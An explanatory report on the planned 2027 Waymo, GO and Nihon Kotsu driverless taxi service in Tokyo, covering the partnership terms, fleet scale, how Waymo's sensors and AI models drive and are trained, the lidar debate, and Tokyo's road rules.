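# The plan by Waymo, GO and Nihon Kotsu for driverless taxis in Tokyo in 2027

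## What did Waymo, GO and Nihon Kotsu agree to do?

Waymo, GO and Nihon Kotsu are preparing a driverless taxi service in Tokyo. Waymo is an American company that develops self-driving cars, GO runs a Japanese taxi-hailing app, and Nihon Kotsu is a Tokyo taxi operator. In September 2026 they announced plans to carry their first public passengers in 2027 and then expand the fleet to around 100 cars. According to News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027*, they want it to be Japan's first commercial driverless taxi service.

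A driverless car runs on public roads with nobody inside who can or must drive it. A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers on request. Waymo has thousands of robotaxis in the United States but none in Japan, where its test cars still have a Nihon Kotsu driver on board.

### The three companies

Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and also raises money from outside investors and lenders. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reported that Waymo raised $16 billion at that valuation in February 2026 and closed its first loan, of $5 billion, in October. Waymo calls its combined sensors, computers and driving software the Waymo Driver, and this system is the "Driver" that it says is learning Tokyo's streets. In December 2024, Waymo announced in *Partnering with Nihon Kotsu and GO on our first international road trip* (2024) that it would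 send its cars to Tokyo, their first destination abroad.

Nihon Kotsu has operated taxis in Tokyo for nearly a hundred years. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Robotaxis Moving Forward in Japan with Partners* (2025) quotes a Waymo statement that calls Nihon Kotsu Tokyo's largest taxi company and GO "a leading Japanese taxi platform". Passengers use GO's app to order taxis with drivers, and will continue to do so after the driverless cars arrive.

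Waymo relies on two closely tied companies, GO for access to customers and Nihon Kotsu for staff and depots. Ichiro Kawanabe chairs GO and sits on Nihon Kotsu's board, according to Waymo's 31 March post *From the road* (2026). The companies have separate presidents, though, Hiroshi Nakajima at GO and Yasuharu Wakabayashi at Nihon Kotsu, and both made statements in the September announcement.

### The levels of driving automation

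The planned service is Level 4 on a scale created by SAE International, an engineering standards body. The scale classifies vehicles by how much of the driving a machine does and what a person must still do. It runs from 0, no automation, to 5.

At Level 2, the car both steers and controls its speed, but a person has to watch the road throughout and remains the driver. Many cars on sale today offer this on motorways. At Level 3, the system does all the driving in certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The person may look away but must stay in the driver's seat and be fit to drive, because the system can prompt them to take over at any time.

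At Level 4, the system does all the driving within set conditions and needs no person ready to take over, so it must be able to bring the car to a safe stop by itself when something fails. A Level 4 car can therefore travel with an empty driver's seat, or with nobody inside on its way to a pickup. Level 5 would remove the set conditions, so the system could drive wherever and whenever a competent human could.

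A Level 4 taxi can drive itself only under those conditions, unlike a car that can go anywhere. They are the places, speeds, weather and times in which the system is designed and approved to drive, and engineers call them its "operational design domain". A service can be Level 4, with nobody required at the wheel, whether it covers three districts in dry weather or a whole city in heavy rain. Passengers therefore can't tell from the label how much of Tokyo they will be able to cross.

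The level also describes what a system is designed to do, even if a company does not yet use it that way. In the current Tokyo trials, the Waymo Driver drives while a safety driver, a trained person at the wheel, supervises it and can take over. The companies have announced plans to remove the safety driver.

### The terms of September 2026

The companies published their plan on 14 September 2026 in the United States (15 September in Japan). According to Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027*, they "have officially agreed to prepare for the commercial launch" of a driverless ride-hailing service. Waymo says it intends to provide the first fully autonomous trips to public riders in 2027. Passengers will be able to book at any hour through the GO app or Waymo's app. The service is to start with "an initial fleet" and expand gradually to around 100 vehicles across "key Tokyo neighborhoods".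 GO's president said the GO app will offer conventional taxis and Waymo's cars side by side, and that the partners are launching "a full commercial service".

Waymo, GO and Nihon Kotsu have committed to preparing for a driverless taxi launch in Tokyo in 2027. The date depends on national and local authorities approving the service, and on the partners finishing validation of both Waymo's technology and the way the three companies run the cars together. *Waymoの無人タクシー、東京で2027年商用化へ* (2026), from the Japanese technology site ケータイ Watch, likewise describes a formal agreement to go ahead with preparations. The standfirst of 石井 (2026), *自動運転タクシーが2027年いよいよ東京を走る｢Waymo｣日本交通､GOが描く商用化への道*, in the business publication Tōyō Keizai, is less precise. It presents the arrival of taxis with nobody in the driver's seat on Tokyo's streets in 2027 as definite, although the companies have stated this only as an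 aim.

Japan's national and local authorities decide whether to approve the service, and the companies can only apply and answer questions. They mention working with government ministries on "the necessary permits and licenses", without naming any. Validation is largely up to Waymo, which says it is using the same safety framework in Tokyo as for its US expansion. The announcement sets no required test result or driving distance, so outsiders can't easily tell how close the partners are to meeting their own standard.

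The agreement still goes well beyond what the three had before. Under their December 2024 partnership, cars were to be brought to Tokyo and adapted to left-hand traffic and dense city streets. The announcement used the term "road trip" and gave no opening date for a service. In February 2026 Waymo (2026) named Tokyo and London among more than 20 further cities for which it was laying the groundwork that year, which left it unclear when people in Tokyo could book a ride. The September text gives a year, two booking channels and an approximate fleet size.

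### Who does what

Waymo's announcement is vague about the division of work. It mentions Waymo's technology, GO's platform and reach among riders, and Nihon Kotsu's long experience of running taxis, and it stops there. A fuller account appears in 环球网's *Waymo宣布拟2027年在东京落地无人驾驶网约车服务* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Huanqiu, which gives the following split:

- GO deals with the local taxi operators and leads the design of the service, from booking to drop-off.
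- Waymo supplies the self-driving technology, the supporting infrastructure and the systems that manage the fleet.
- Nihon Kotsu handles daily operations on the ground, looks after the depots and supports users locally.

These roles come from a single press report, which does not link to a document in which the companies set them out. Nihon Kotsu's operating role still looks well founded, because it fits what the companies had already been doing. Silicon Republic's *Alphabet-owned Waymo to test robotaxis in Tokyo* (2024) reported that Nihon Kotsu would oversee the management and servicing of the cars under the 2024 arrangement. By April 2025, Nihon Kotsu had set up a new depot for the cars, and Waymo had trained staff from both Japanese companies to run an autonomous fleet.

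GO's role is less clear, because the Chinese phrase for the taxi operators it would deal with could mean Nihon Kotsu alone or several companies. If it means several, other taxi firms might one day run Waymo's cars too. Otherwise, the arrangement is limited to the three partners.

### The US service beside the Tokyo plan

Waymo said in the September announcement that its American service covered 15 cities and provided over half a million trips a week. Tokyo would be a small addition by either measure. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported in October that the company had 4,000 vehicles and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. A hundred cars would be 2.5% of the current fleet and 0.5% of the planned one.

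A comparison with single cities is more useful. Waymo says little about where its cars are, but the news agency Bloomberg has estimated how many are in each city, and *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) reported those estimates at the start of September. Some of them are shown below, along with the Tokyo plan.

| Metropolitan area | Cars | Service area (km²) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 860 |
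| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 310 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | over 900 |
| Austin | over 300 | over 390 |
| Nashville | over 100 | 155 |
| Dallas | 100 | 130 |
| Tokyo (planned) | around 100 | not disclosed |

At its full announced size, the Tokyo service would have about as many cars as the one in Dallas. Going by the table, 100 cars would cover roughly 35 square kilometres at the density Waymo uses in Los Angeles and 180 at the density it uses in Phoenix. The 23 wards at the centre of Tokyo cover about 630 square kilometres, so most of central Tokyo will lie outside the service even with 100 cars, unless Waymo spreads them much more thinly than in any of these American cities.

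The weekly trip figure needs more caution. In February, Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. Its post of 31 March gave "over half a million trips every week", when the service ran in 10 cities. By September, five more cities had opened, but the figure was unchanged. Growth was fast until the spring, but the published numbers seem to show none since.

Part of the explanation is that "over half a million" is a minimum, so it can stay true for a long time, and part is that Waymo's service in the added cities was new and small. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported on 2 September that Waymo was only gradually letting in users in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, from tens of thousands who had signed up. Waymo opened San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio to anyone with the app on 14 October, according to its post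 that day, *From the road* (2026). When the companies announced the Tokyo plan, at least three of the 15 cities were not yet fully open.

California's state regulator, the Public Utilities Commission, collects a more exact count of rides there. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. Rides had averaged only around 288,000 a week in July and August, after Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months. September's rate was only about 8% above the previous weekly peak, in April. Growth in Waymo's largest market had slowed, so rounding alone does not explain the flat national figure.

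The California count also suggests that Waymo now provides well over 500,000 trips a week nationally. If the national total in September was exactly 500,000, California accounted for seven in ten trips, yet San Francisco and Los Angeles together have only a little more than half of the cars. Either cars elsewhere carry far fewer passengers or the total is higher than Waymo's "more than 500,000" implies. The newest figure, from the market research firm Sacra, is also "more than 500,000", as of 4 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) reported in February that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, had forecast over a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. Neither the California data nor Sacra's figure shows the company close to that.

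At the stated minimum, 4,000 cars and 500,000 trips a week come to about 125 trips per car per week, or 18 a day. A hundred cars in Tokyo would provide about 12,500 trips a week at that rate. The American average may not carry over to Tokyo, where traffic, trip lengths and competition from trains are different, but it gives an idea of the size of the three companies' announced plan.

### What the companies have not disclosed

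The September announcement leaves out much of what a passenger, a competitor or a regulator would want to know.

- **The area.** "Key Tokyo neighborhoods" is the whole description. The trials have covered seven wards since April 2025, but the announcement does not tie the service to them.
- **The month.** A first public trip in December 2027 would meet the target as well as one in January.
- **The size of the first fleet, and the date by which it is to reach 100.** The companies could open with a handful of cars.
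- **Who may ride at first.** Waymo's recent American openings began with people from a waiting list, and "public riders" in Tokyo could likewise mean a limited group for the first weeks or months.
- **The money.** The announcement does not mention how the three will split revenue, who will own the cars or who will bear the losses of the early period. It gives no fares either, though the standfirst of the article by 石井 has them staying as they are.
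- **The car.** No model is named. Toyota is to build cars for Waymo that start running in 2027, but at the end of October the companies had yet to determine where, according to News On Japan's *Toyota to Launch Self-Driving Taxis in 2027*.

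## How does a Waymo car drive without a person?

A Waymo car drives by repeating a short cycle many times a second. Its sensors measure the surroundings. Its computer identifies what is there, predicts what each road user may do next, chooses a path, and controls the steering, braking and acceleration to follow it. All of this happens on board. Staff elsewhere can respond to the car's requests for information or suggest a path, but the car keeps driving itself.

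Waymo has described the system's overall structure in blog posts. Its research papers give exact methods and numbers, but for research models that may differ from the software in the cars.

### What the sensors measure

Waymo combines three main kinds of sensor because they fail in different conditions.

Cameras record colour and fine detail, so they can read a sign or tell a red light from a green one. But they measure distance only indirectly, and dirt, raindrops, ice or glare can spoil the picture.

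Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, which gives the distance to whatever they hit. Many of these measurements together form a 3D picture of the street. Because lidar supplies its own light, it works as well at night as by day, but it can't tell the colour of a traffic light. Heavy spray and highly reflective signs can also distort its measurements.

Radar uses radio waves to directly measure how fast an object is moving towards or away from the car. Radio waves pass through rain, fog and dust that would block a camera's view. Radar gives a coarser picture than cameras or lidar, so it is poor at identifying objects.

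Waymo (2024) says its sixth and newest sensor set has 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and several microphones, with overlapping views up to 500 metres away. The electric-vehicle news site Electrek reports that the previous set had 29 cameras and five lidars, and that the new one has 42% fewer sensors overall.

Waymo could drop more than half of the cameras because each new one has a resolution of 17 megapixels. In a February post on the new sensor set, Waymo (2026) also described short-range lidars that measure to the centimetre near cyclists, pedestrians and opening car doors, and cleaning systems for the cameras. The microphones often pick up a siren before the emergency vehicle comes into view. Waymo says the new set costs less and works better than the old one, but the post includes no detection rates to show that it works better.

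### From measurements to a scene

Before it opens a service, Waymo makes a detailed map of the area's lanes, kerbs, traffic lights and other fixed features. By matching sensor data to these features, software can locate a car far more precisely than satellite navigation can.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares the map to a memory that the software uses as an input alongside the sensors. The map helps most in poor visibility and on complicated roads. It also leaves more computing power for new things such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. Because the map is only one input, the sensors can in principle correct it when a street has changed.

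The software then has to identify everything that is not on the map. It does this with the Waymo Foundation Model, a large AI model that underlies the whole system. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) divides the model into three parts.

The Sensor Fusion Encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and handles fast reactions. It produces a list of objects and "embeddings", sets of numbers that carry information the list leaves out. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo research model that receives each road user's position, direction, speed and the size of a box drawn around it, for each moment of the past few seconds. To build that history, the software must match a cyclist in the latest data to the same cyclist a moment earlier. Engineers call this tracking, and it shows whether someone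 is speeding up or drifting sideways.

The Driving VLM handles rare scenes that require general knowledge. A VLM, or vision-language model, interprets images and text together, and Waymo trained this one using Google's Gemini. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning on the road ahead. The VLM can prompt the car to turn around or take another route, whereas a system that looked only for free space would drive past if the next lane were clear. The VLM can also help interpret a police officer's hand signals. Waymo says such models are too slow to control a car in real time and poor at judging space on their own, so the VLM supplies hints while the encoder supports the immediate driving.

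The third part, the World Decoder, uses the results of the other two to predict what other road users will do and generate possible paths for the car. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, also lists text prompts among the Foundation Model's inputs and written rationales among its outputs. These rationales could help engineers trace why a car behaved as it did.

### Predicting and choosing a path

Road users react to each other, so software that forecast each one separately could produce futures that don't fit together. The research model that Baniodeh and colleagues tested forecasts them jointly, in much the same way as a language model writes text. A language model picks one piece of a word at a time, based on everything before it. The driving model picks small movements from a fixed vocabulary, for eight road users at once, with the Waymo car among them. The probability of a whole future is a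 product:

p(A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ | S) = p(A₁ | S) × p(A₂ | A₁, S) × … × p(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁, S)

Here S is the scene (the road layout, the traffic lights and everyone's recent movements), and A₁ is the set of movements that all eight make in the first time step. The model picks each movement within a step independently of the others in that step, but based on all the movements in earlier steps. If the car slows down early in a predicted future, the cyclist's later movements in that future can reflect it.

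The model draws each movement at random according to these probabilities, so each run produces a different future. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of how likely each outcome is. If a cyclist pulls out in 90 of 128 runs, the estimated chance is about 70%.

To test the model as a driver, the researchers adapted it to plan only the Waymo car's movements along a given route. At every step, the model generated 128 possible plans. The software favored typical plans, choosing the one closest on average to all the others, with a bonus for making progress. The size of the bonus determined how assertively the car drove. The simulator carried out only the first tenth of a second of the chosen plan before the process repeated.

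In Waymo's real cars, a separate validation layer then checks the proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks it if it breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls this layer independent, but the World Decoder produces some of the signals it uses. If the system fails to detect an object, the validation layer may be unable to account for it either. In its two accounts of the layer, Waymo doesn't disclose how often the layer blocks a path or how often it misses a bad one.

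### A cyclist and a parked van

An example with invented figures shows how the parts work together. A Waymo car is travelling at 30 km/h on a narrow street, keeping left as in Japan. A cyclist is riding close to the kerb 20 metres ahead at 15 km/h, and a van is parked 15 metres beyond the cyclist. If neither changed speed, the car would draw level with the cyclist in 4.8 seconds, when the cyclist would be beside the van and would need the middle of the road to pass it.

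1. The cameras pick out the cyclist and the van. Lidar measures the distance to each and the width of the gap between the van and the opposite kerb, and radar measures the cyclist's speed.
2. The encoder lists both as objects. The van has not moved for several seconds, which suggests that it is parked, and the map supplies the edges of the road.
3. The decoder predicts several futures. In most of them the cyclist swings out to the right around the van. In some the cyclist brakes behind it, and in a few the van's door opens and the cyclist swerves further out.
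4. The software compares paths for the car. Carrying on at 30 km/h would put it beside the cyclist at the narrowest point. With gentle braking, at 1.5 metres per second squared, it would match the cyclist's speed in 2.8 seconds and still be 14 metres behind. The software chooses to slow down and follow.
5. The validation layer checks that path and lets it through.
6. The car begins to brake. At 30 km/h it covers about 0.8 metres in a tenth of a second, and then the software can revise the plan with new measurements.

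The cyclist now swings out, so the runs in which the cyclist waited behind the van no longer apply. If the van's door also opens, the short-range lidar can measure how much room is left, and the car can brake harder.

A cyclist completely hidden by the van is a harder problem, because the car can't track anyone its sensors haven't detected. It has to pass the van slowly enough to stop if someone appears. Halving the speed, for example from 30 to 15 km/h, cuts the braking distance to a quarter. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars on American streets have had 86% fewer injury-causing crashes involving cyclists than estimated for human drivers on comparable roads.

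### How Waymo trains the system

Waymo adapts the Foundation Model to three tasks. The Driver controls the car, the Simulator generates traffic situations for practice, and the Critic evaluates the driving. For each task, Waymo first trains a large "teacher" model. The teachers are too big to make real-time decisions in a car, or to simulate and evaluate hundreds of millions of miles at a reasonable cost, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce the teachers' outputs, a method called distillation. The student Driver, which has the same overall structure as the Foundation Model, runs in the cars.

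Waymo uses the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic to improve the driving in two loops. In the inner loop, the Driver is trained in simulation with rewards and penalties for its actions. In the outer loop, the Critic flags poor driving in recordings of real trips, and Waymo generates better alternatives to use as training data. The new version is then tested in the Simulator, where the Critic checks that the fault is gone. Waymo sends the new version to the cars only after a safety review.

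Using one model for all three tasks saves work, but it could repeat a mistake in all of them. If the Foundation Model's predictions of how cyclists behave in Tokyo were wrong, the simulated cyclists might behave wrongly too, and the Critic might not detect the error. Waymo recognises part of this danger, warning that without a good Critic the Driver risks "grading its own homework". The main protection is that Waymo also uses human judgement and recordings of real traffic.

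Baniodeh and colleagues measured how much driving improves with larger models and more data. They trained 84 models with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The data came from 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. Each model received five seconds of history and had to predict the next 11 seconds.

Prediction error fell smoothly as the computing power used for training rose. The best results came from enlarging the model and the data together. The paper's formulas give about 4.3 times as many parameters and 2.8 times as many training examples for ten times the computing power. The best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model for the same computing power. This is useful in a car because a small model can respond faster.

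A model that predicts better may not drive better, because small errors can build up once it controls the car. The researchers therefore let the models drive in 30-second simulations. A run failed if the car caused a collision, or if it travelled much farther or much less far than the human driver had in the same situation. Failures also fell as training increased.

This is good evidence that Waymo can improve its software by scaling it up, within limits. The curves flattened towards a minimum, perhaps because the models worked from a simplified description of each scene. The measure of failure also favoured driving that resembled a human's, so a car could fail for sensibly waiting longer than the human did. The experiment took place entirely in simulation, so it provides little evidence of how many real crashes a larger model would prevent.

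Some models trained only on the movements of other road users still learned to predict how the Waymo car would move. Ten miles of such observation were as useful as two to three miles of demonstration by a safety driver. A test car in a new city could therefore gather useful training data from the traffic around it. However, all of the data in this result came from Waymo's own cars, and recordings from other vehicles might be less useful.

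### Simulating rare events

Some dangerous events are so rare that even a large fleet seldom meets them, so Waymo relies on "closed-loop" simulation, in which the surrounding traffic responds to the car. Replaying a recording is a poor test because the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. For example, if the car brakes earlier than it did originally, the driver behind doesn't react.

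The simulated sensor data must change too, since a car on a different path would have a different view. One method builds a 3D model of a recorded street and computes the view from a new position. This works well near the original route, but the image degrades further away, where the recording has gaps. Models that generate scenes can fill those gaps. For example, NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for self-driving cars, describes simulating a right turn at a junction where the recorded car went straight on.

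*SceneDiffuser* describes an earlier Waymo system for generating simulated traffic, which engineers could steer with fixed rules and written prompts. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates matching camera and lidar data. It is based on Genie 3, a model from Google DeepMind that creates interactive 3D scenes. Genie 3 learned from a huge and varied collection of videos, so Waymo's version can generate things that the fleet has never recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant.

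Engineers can change the car's driving in these scenes, rearrange the road and the other road users, or alter the weather and time of day with a written prompt. For the parked van, they could start with a recording of an empty street, add the van and the cyclist, make it a rainy evening, and have the car brake a second later.

Errors can also accumulate in generated scenes. *HelloWorld* (2026), which describes a similar system from outside Waymo, explains that the driving model reacts to generated images and the world model builds new images on its own earlier ones, so both gradually diverge from the recorded drive.

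Invented events may also be physically impossible. *Sensor2Sensor* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) warned that scenes generated from scratch often have unrealistic motion and poor sensor detail, which makes them unsuitable for validating a self-driving car. Most of these researchers worked at Waymo, which had announced its World Model three months before the paper came out.

The researchers instead start from ordinary dashcam videos in which the event really happened. A dashcam has one camera and no lidar, so they trained a model to supply the missing data. They rebuilt about 100,000 ten-second scenes in 3D from Waymo's recordings and computed what a dashcam would have shown in each. The model then learned to turn the dashcam view into eight camera views and lidar data.

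Twenty-six people compared the new method's output with that of two other methods. For dashcam footage, they ranked the new method first in 83% of the image comparisons and 68% of the lidar ones, which shows that its output looks more realistic than the alternatives. The rankings don't show whether a car would react to it exactly as it would to the real street, which is especially uncertain because the model has to invent most of what lies beside and behind the dashcam. The method seems most useful for finding situations to test, with real driving still needed to confirm the results.

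### The dispute over lidar and maps

Some of Waymo's competitors rely mainly on cameras and use little or no detailed mapping. The best known is Tesla, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, has dismissed lidar as a "fool's errand" (Carscoops, *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand*, 2026). Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, disagrees. He thinks camera-only systems stop getting safer well before they are safe enough to drive with nobody at the wheel, according to *Musk a qualifié le lidar de « quête vaine »*.

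The case for cameras is that people drive mostly by sight, on roads designed for sight. Cameras are also cheap enough to put in every car a company sells, so the company can collect data from far more roads than a taxi fleet covers. If its cars don't need a detailed map, the company can enter a new city without surveying it first. If good software can get nearly everything it needs from images, lidar adds cost for little benefit.

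Some research suggests that cameras alone can work about as well as cameras combined with other sensors. *PRIX* (2025) presents a camera-only driving model that rivals the best systems with several sensors. *WZPlanner* (2026) compares cameras alone with cameras plus lidar on real roads, using a score from 0 to 1 that falls with missed objects and false alarms. Overall, the two were almost equal, at 0.840 and 0.844. Cameras alone did slightly better at finding lanes (0.895 against 0.882), while adding lidar helped in road works (0.549 against 0.509). The study used only three driving scenarios for training and one for testing, so differences this small may not hold elsewhere.

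Lidar can also help in ways that such comparisons miss. In *Let LiDAR Decide Where to Look* (2026), lidar was most useful for choosing which parts of the camera images to process. The system planned much worse without 3D positions, though lidar's usefulness did not come from giving the system more detail.

Waymo's strongest argument for using lidar as well as cameras concerns rare cases, which barely affect average scores. A driverless car has no driver to notice that low sun has blinded a camera, so it needs a second sensor that fails for different reasons. Suppose cameras miss a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters and lidar once in 1,000. If the failures were unrelated, both would miss the same pedestrian only once in ten million encounters. Real failures are partly related, since heavy rain affects both sensors, but the gain could still be large. *PRIX* itself describes lidar as important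 for robustness.

Waymo says that more than 200 million driverless miles have proved lidar indispensable. Those miles show that a car with cameras, radar and lidar can drive without a person, but they don't show that lidar is necessary, because Waymo has not run a comparable driverless fleet on cameras alone. A rival with a similar record on cameras alone would disprove Waymo's claim. Falling lidar prices weaken the argument that lidar is too expensive.

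Companies disagree over maps largely because they run different kinds of business. A carmaker wants its system to work wherever its customers drive, and keeping every road mapped would take a lot of work. A taxi service uses the same streets all day in a limited area, so the effort is easier to justify. For around 100 cars in a few Tokyo neighbourhoods, the extra information seems worth the work of mapping, although mapping will slow any later expansion.

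The two sides also differ over "end-to-end" systems, in which one model turns raw images directly into steering commands. Supporters say that such a model can learn which details matter, while a list of objects discards some of them. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models "still hallucinate", and a car on the road can't start again after a mistake. Waymo also describes upgrading a driver-assistance system until it needs no driver as a "false summit". Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* treats this as a criticism of Tesla.

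In practice, Waymo's approach is closer to end-to-end learning than this suggests. Waymo also trains its Foundation Model end to end, and it promoted the benefits of doing so to journalists in Tokyo in March (Waymo, 2026). It adds explicit lists of objects and a separate check on each path, which make the system easier to test and its mistakes easier to trace.

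## What has been done to prepare for Tokyo's streets, and with which cars?

Waymo has been preparing its driving system, the Waymo Driver, for Tokyo since early 2025, using electric Jaguars. Nihon Kotsu's taxi drivers first drove the cars themselves, then supervised while the system drove. Toyota will build a second model, which is to start running in Japan in 2027. The companies have not announced which model will carry the first Tokyo passengers.

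### From mapping to automated driving

Under the test agreement of December 2024, Waymo would ship Jaguar I-Paces to Tokyo, Nihon Kotsu's drivers would use them to map part of the city, and simulations would show how well the software handled an unfamiliar place. Waymo spokesperson Sandy Karp said at the time that the company had no plans to carry riders in Tokyo. Nikkei Asia's *Google’s Waymo to test-drive robotaxis in Tokyo early next year* nevertheless described the tests as collecting map data for a commercial robotaxi service. The three companies announced such a service 21 months after the agreement.

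Some of Nihon Kotsu's crews trained with Waymo in Phoenix before the tests began. The partners also set up training for emergency services, according to The Robot Report's *Waymo to begin testing robotaxis on Tokyo public roads* (2025). On 10 April 2025 they showed one of the cars at Takanawa Gateway City, with the president of the railway company JR East as guest of honour. Reuters' *Waymo to begin data collection in Tokyo with driver-operated test rides* (2025) reported that day that 25 Jaguars would start collecting data the following week.

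The cars were to cover seven wards: Minato, Shinjuku, Shibuya, Chiyoda, Chūō, Shinagawa and Kōtō. These include the main government and office districts, the crowded streets around Shinjuku and Shibuya stations, and wide roads on reclaimed land by the bay. They cover about 140 square kilometres, a little over a fifth of the area of Tokyo's 23 wards. A hundred cars spread across all seven would be almost as dense as Waymo's fleet in Dallas, so the full fleet could plausibly serve the whole test area, although a handful of cars at the opening would be too few.

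Waymo (2025) said it used manual driving to collect sensor data for detailed 3D maps of the streets and to record how professional taxi drivers drove in the city. Engineers then used the maps to build a simulation of central Tokyo, where they tested the software.

Waymo has not published the date when the cars began driving themselves. In a post on 10 October 2025, it said only that it was adapting its technology and operations to Tokyo. Automated driving, with Nihon Kotsu crew members behind the wheel, had begun by 27 March 2026, when Waymo briefed Japanese motoring journalists. According to the September 2026 announcement, the cars had driven autonomously "over the past year". Taken literally, this means they started around September 2025, but the phrase may be loose, and any date from then until March 2026 would fit.

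Waymo briefed reporters again on 19 August 2026 about its technology and the state of its work in Japan, according to ケータイ Watch's *「Waymo」の自動運転技術のカギは“検証のループ”、ソフトウェア担当がそのしくみを解説* (2026). The companies have not announced any test in Tokyo with an empty driver's seat. In American cities, Waymo has usually carried its own employees in driverless cars before accepting public passengers, so at least one stage of testing probably remains.

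The only published figure for the size of the test fleet is the original 25 cars, and the companies have not said how far the cars have driven. As a rough upper estimate, 25 cars each driving 200 kilometres every day from mid-April 2025 to early December 2026 would have covered about 3 million kilometres, much of it under manual control. At the March briefing, Waymo said its cars had driven 300 million kilometres without a driver in the United States. Unless the test fleet has grown a great deal, Tokyo accounts for at most about 1% of Waymo's experience.

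### How Tokyo's streets differ

Waymo says its system has to handle left-hand traffic, narrow roads and dense crowds in Tokyo, but it has published little about how the system does this. Japan's road rules and street layouts give a better idea of the work involved.

Because Japan drives on the left, cars turn right across oncoming traffic, and tight left turns cross the path of cyclists and pedestrians on the near side. People stepping off the kerb also check for cars from the opposite direction to that in America. A model trained on American streets can therefore wrongly predict how people and vehicles will move, and from which side. Engineers could mirror American recordings to produce left-hand training data, but the lettering on signs would be backwards and the people would still behave as Americans do. Driving in London should provide more useful data, since Waymo is preparing a service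 there and Britain also drives on the left.

Many of Tokyo's side streets are less than 4 metres wide and have no pavement, only a painted line at the edge, if that. Pedestrians, cyclists and cars share the same surface, so the software can't assume that someone walking beside the car is safely out of its way. The I-Pace is about 1.9 metres wide, compared with 1.7 metres for the Toyota JPN Taxi, a common cab in Tokyo. Two I-Paces meeting on a 4-metre street would have 20 centimetres to spare in total, even before counting the sensors that stick out from the sides of Waymo's cars. One of them would have to wait at a wider spot or reverse. Human drivers settle who goes first with a wave or a flash of the headlights, so a driverless car has to interpret those signals and show the other driver what it will do.

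During the tests, on 1 September 2026, Japan also cut the default speed limit on ordinary roads without a centre line or other division from 60 to 30 km/h. This helps a cautious automated car because the traffic around it should be slower. But some drivers will keep to their old speeds, so the software can't rely on the legal limit alone to predict what people will do.

Cyclists are harder to predict in Tokyo than in most American cities. They normally have to ride on the left of the road, but they may use some pavements and may ride towards oncoming cars on many one-way streets. Since April 2026, a driver who passes a cyclist without enough room to the side must slow to a speed that is safe for the gap. The car must therefore measure the gap and adjust its speed, or stay behind the cyclist. Tokyo also has rented electric scooters. Waymo included a video of an e-scooter rider falling in slides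 for a council of Japan's transport ministry, though its service then ran only in American cities.

Dense crowds pose a different problem, because a car that waits until nobody is near it may never move. At Shibuya's best-known crossing, pedestrians walk in every direction at once while all the cars wait, which is simple for the software as long as people clear the road in time. Turning left at an ordinary junction is harder, because pedestrians crossing the street the car is turning into also have a green light, and stragglers can keep crossing until the lights change. The car has to edge forward enough to get through without rushing anyone. People in a crowd also hide one another from the sensors, so a child may come into view only at the last moment.

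The driving system also needs new training to read Japanese signs and signals. The stop sign is a red triangle pointing down. At many junctions the main light stays red while a green arrow below it lets traffic go in one direction, so a system that stopped at every red light would block the road. American drivers may usually turn right on red after stopping, but Japanese drivers may not turn on red unless an arrow or a special sign allows it. That sign is a blue arrow on a white board, which is easily confused with the one-way sign, a white arrow on blue. Many streets are closed to cars at certain hours, such as when children walk to school, and the times are written in Japanese on small plates. At railway level crossings, drivers must stop before crossing even when no train is coming.

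For a taxi, stopping is as important as driving. Japanese law bans even brief stops within 5 metres of a junction or pedestrian crossing, and within 10 metres of a bus stop during service hours. Late on weekday evenings, taxis in part of Ginza may pick up passengers only at fixed stands. On a 4-metre street, an I-Pace stopped at the kerb would leave 2.1 metres, too little for most cars to pass comfortably. Human taxi drivers often stop anyway and move on if someone needs to get by. A driverless service can choose permitted stopping places in advance and send passengers to them, but passengers then have to walk further. It also needs an alternative in case a delivery van is blocking the chosen place.

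Expressways are the least certain part of the plan. Waymo told the ministry's council that its American cars could drive at up to motorway speeds. Central Tokyo's expressways are slower than American freeways, but they have sharp bends and short slip roads, some of which join from the right, next to the faster traffic. At the March briefing, GO's chairman, Ichiro Kawanabe, described test driving on everything from wide main roads to narrow local streets, but did not mention expressways. Even in the United States, Waymo's access to fast roads has been unreliable. According to The Robot Report, California's vehicle regulator barred its cars from the state's freeways. The Tokyo service could open without using expressways, but trips to Haneda airport and across the city would often take longer.

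### What Waymo reports and what others have seen

In September Waymo described its cars as "confidently navigating narrow neighborhood roads" and moving safely through dense crowds, but its account of the tests contains no measurements. The most useful figure would be how often the safety drivers had to take over. California has for years published such counts for self-driving cars tested there. They have well-known weaknesses, since companies differ in when they tell their drivers to step in, but a falling rate in the same seven wards would still be better evidence than a description.

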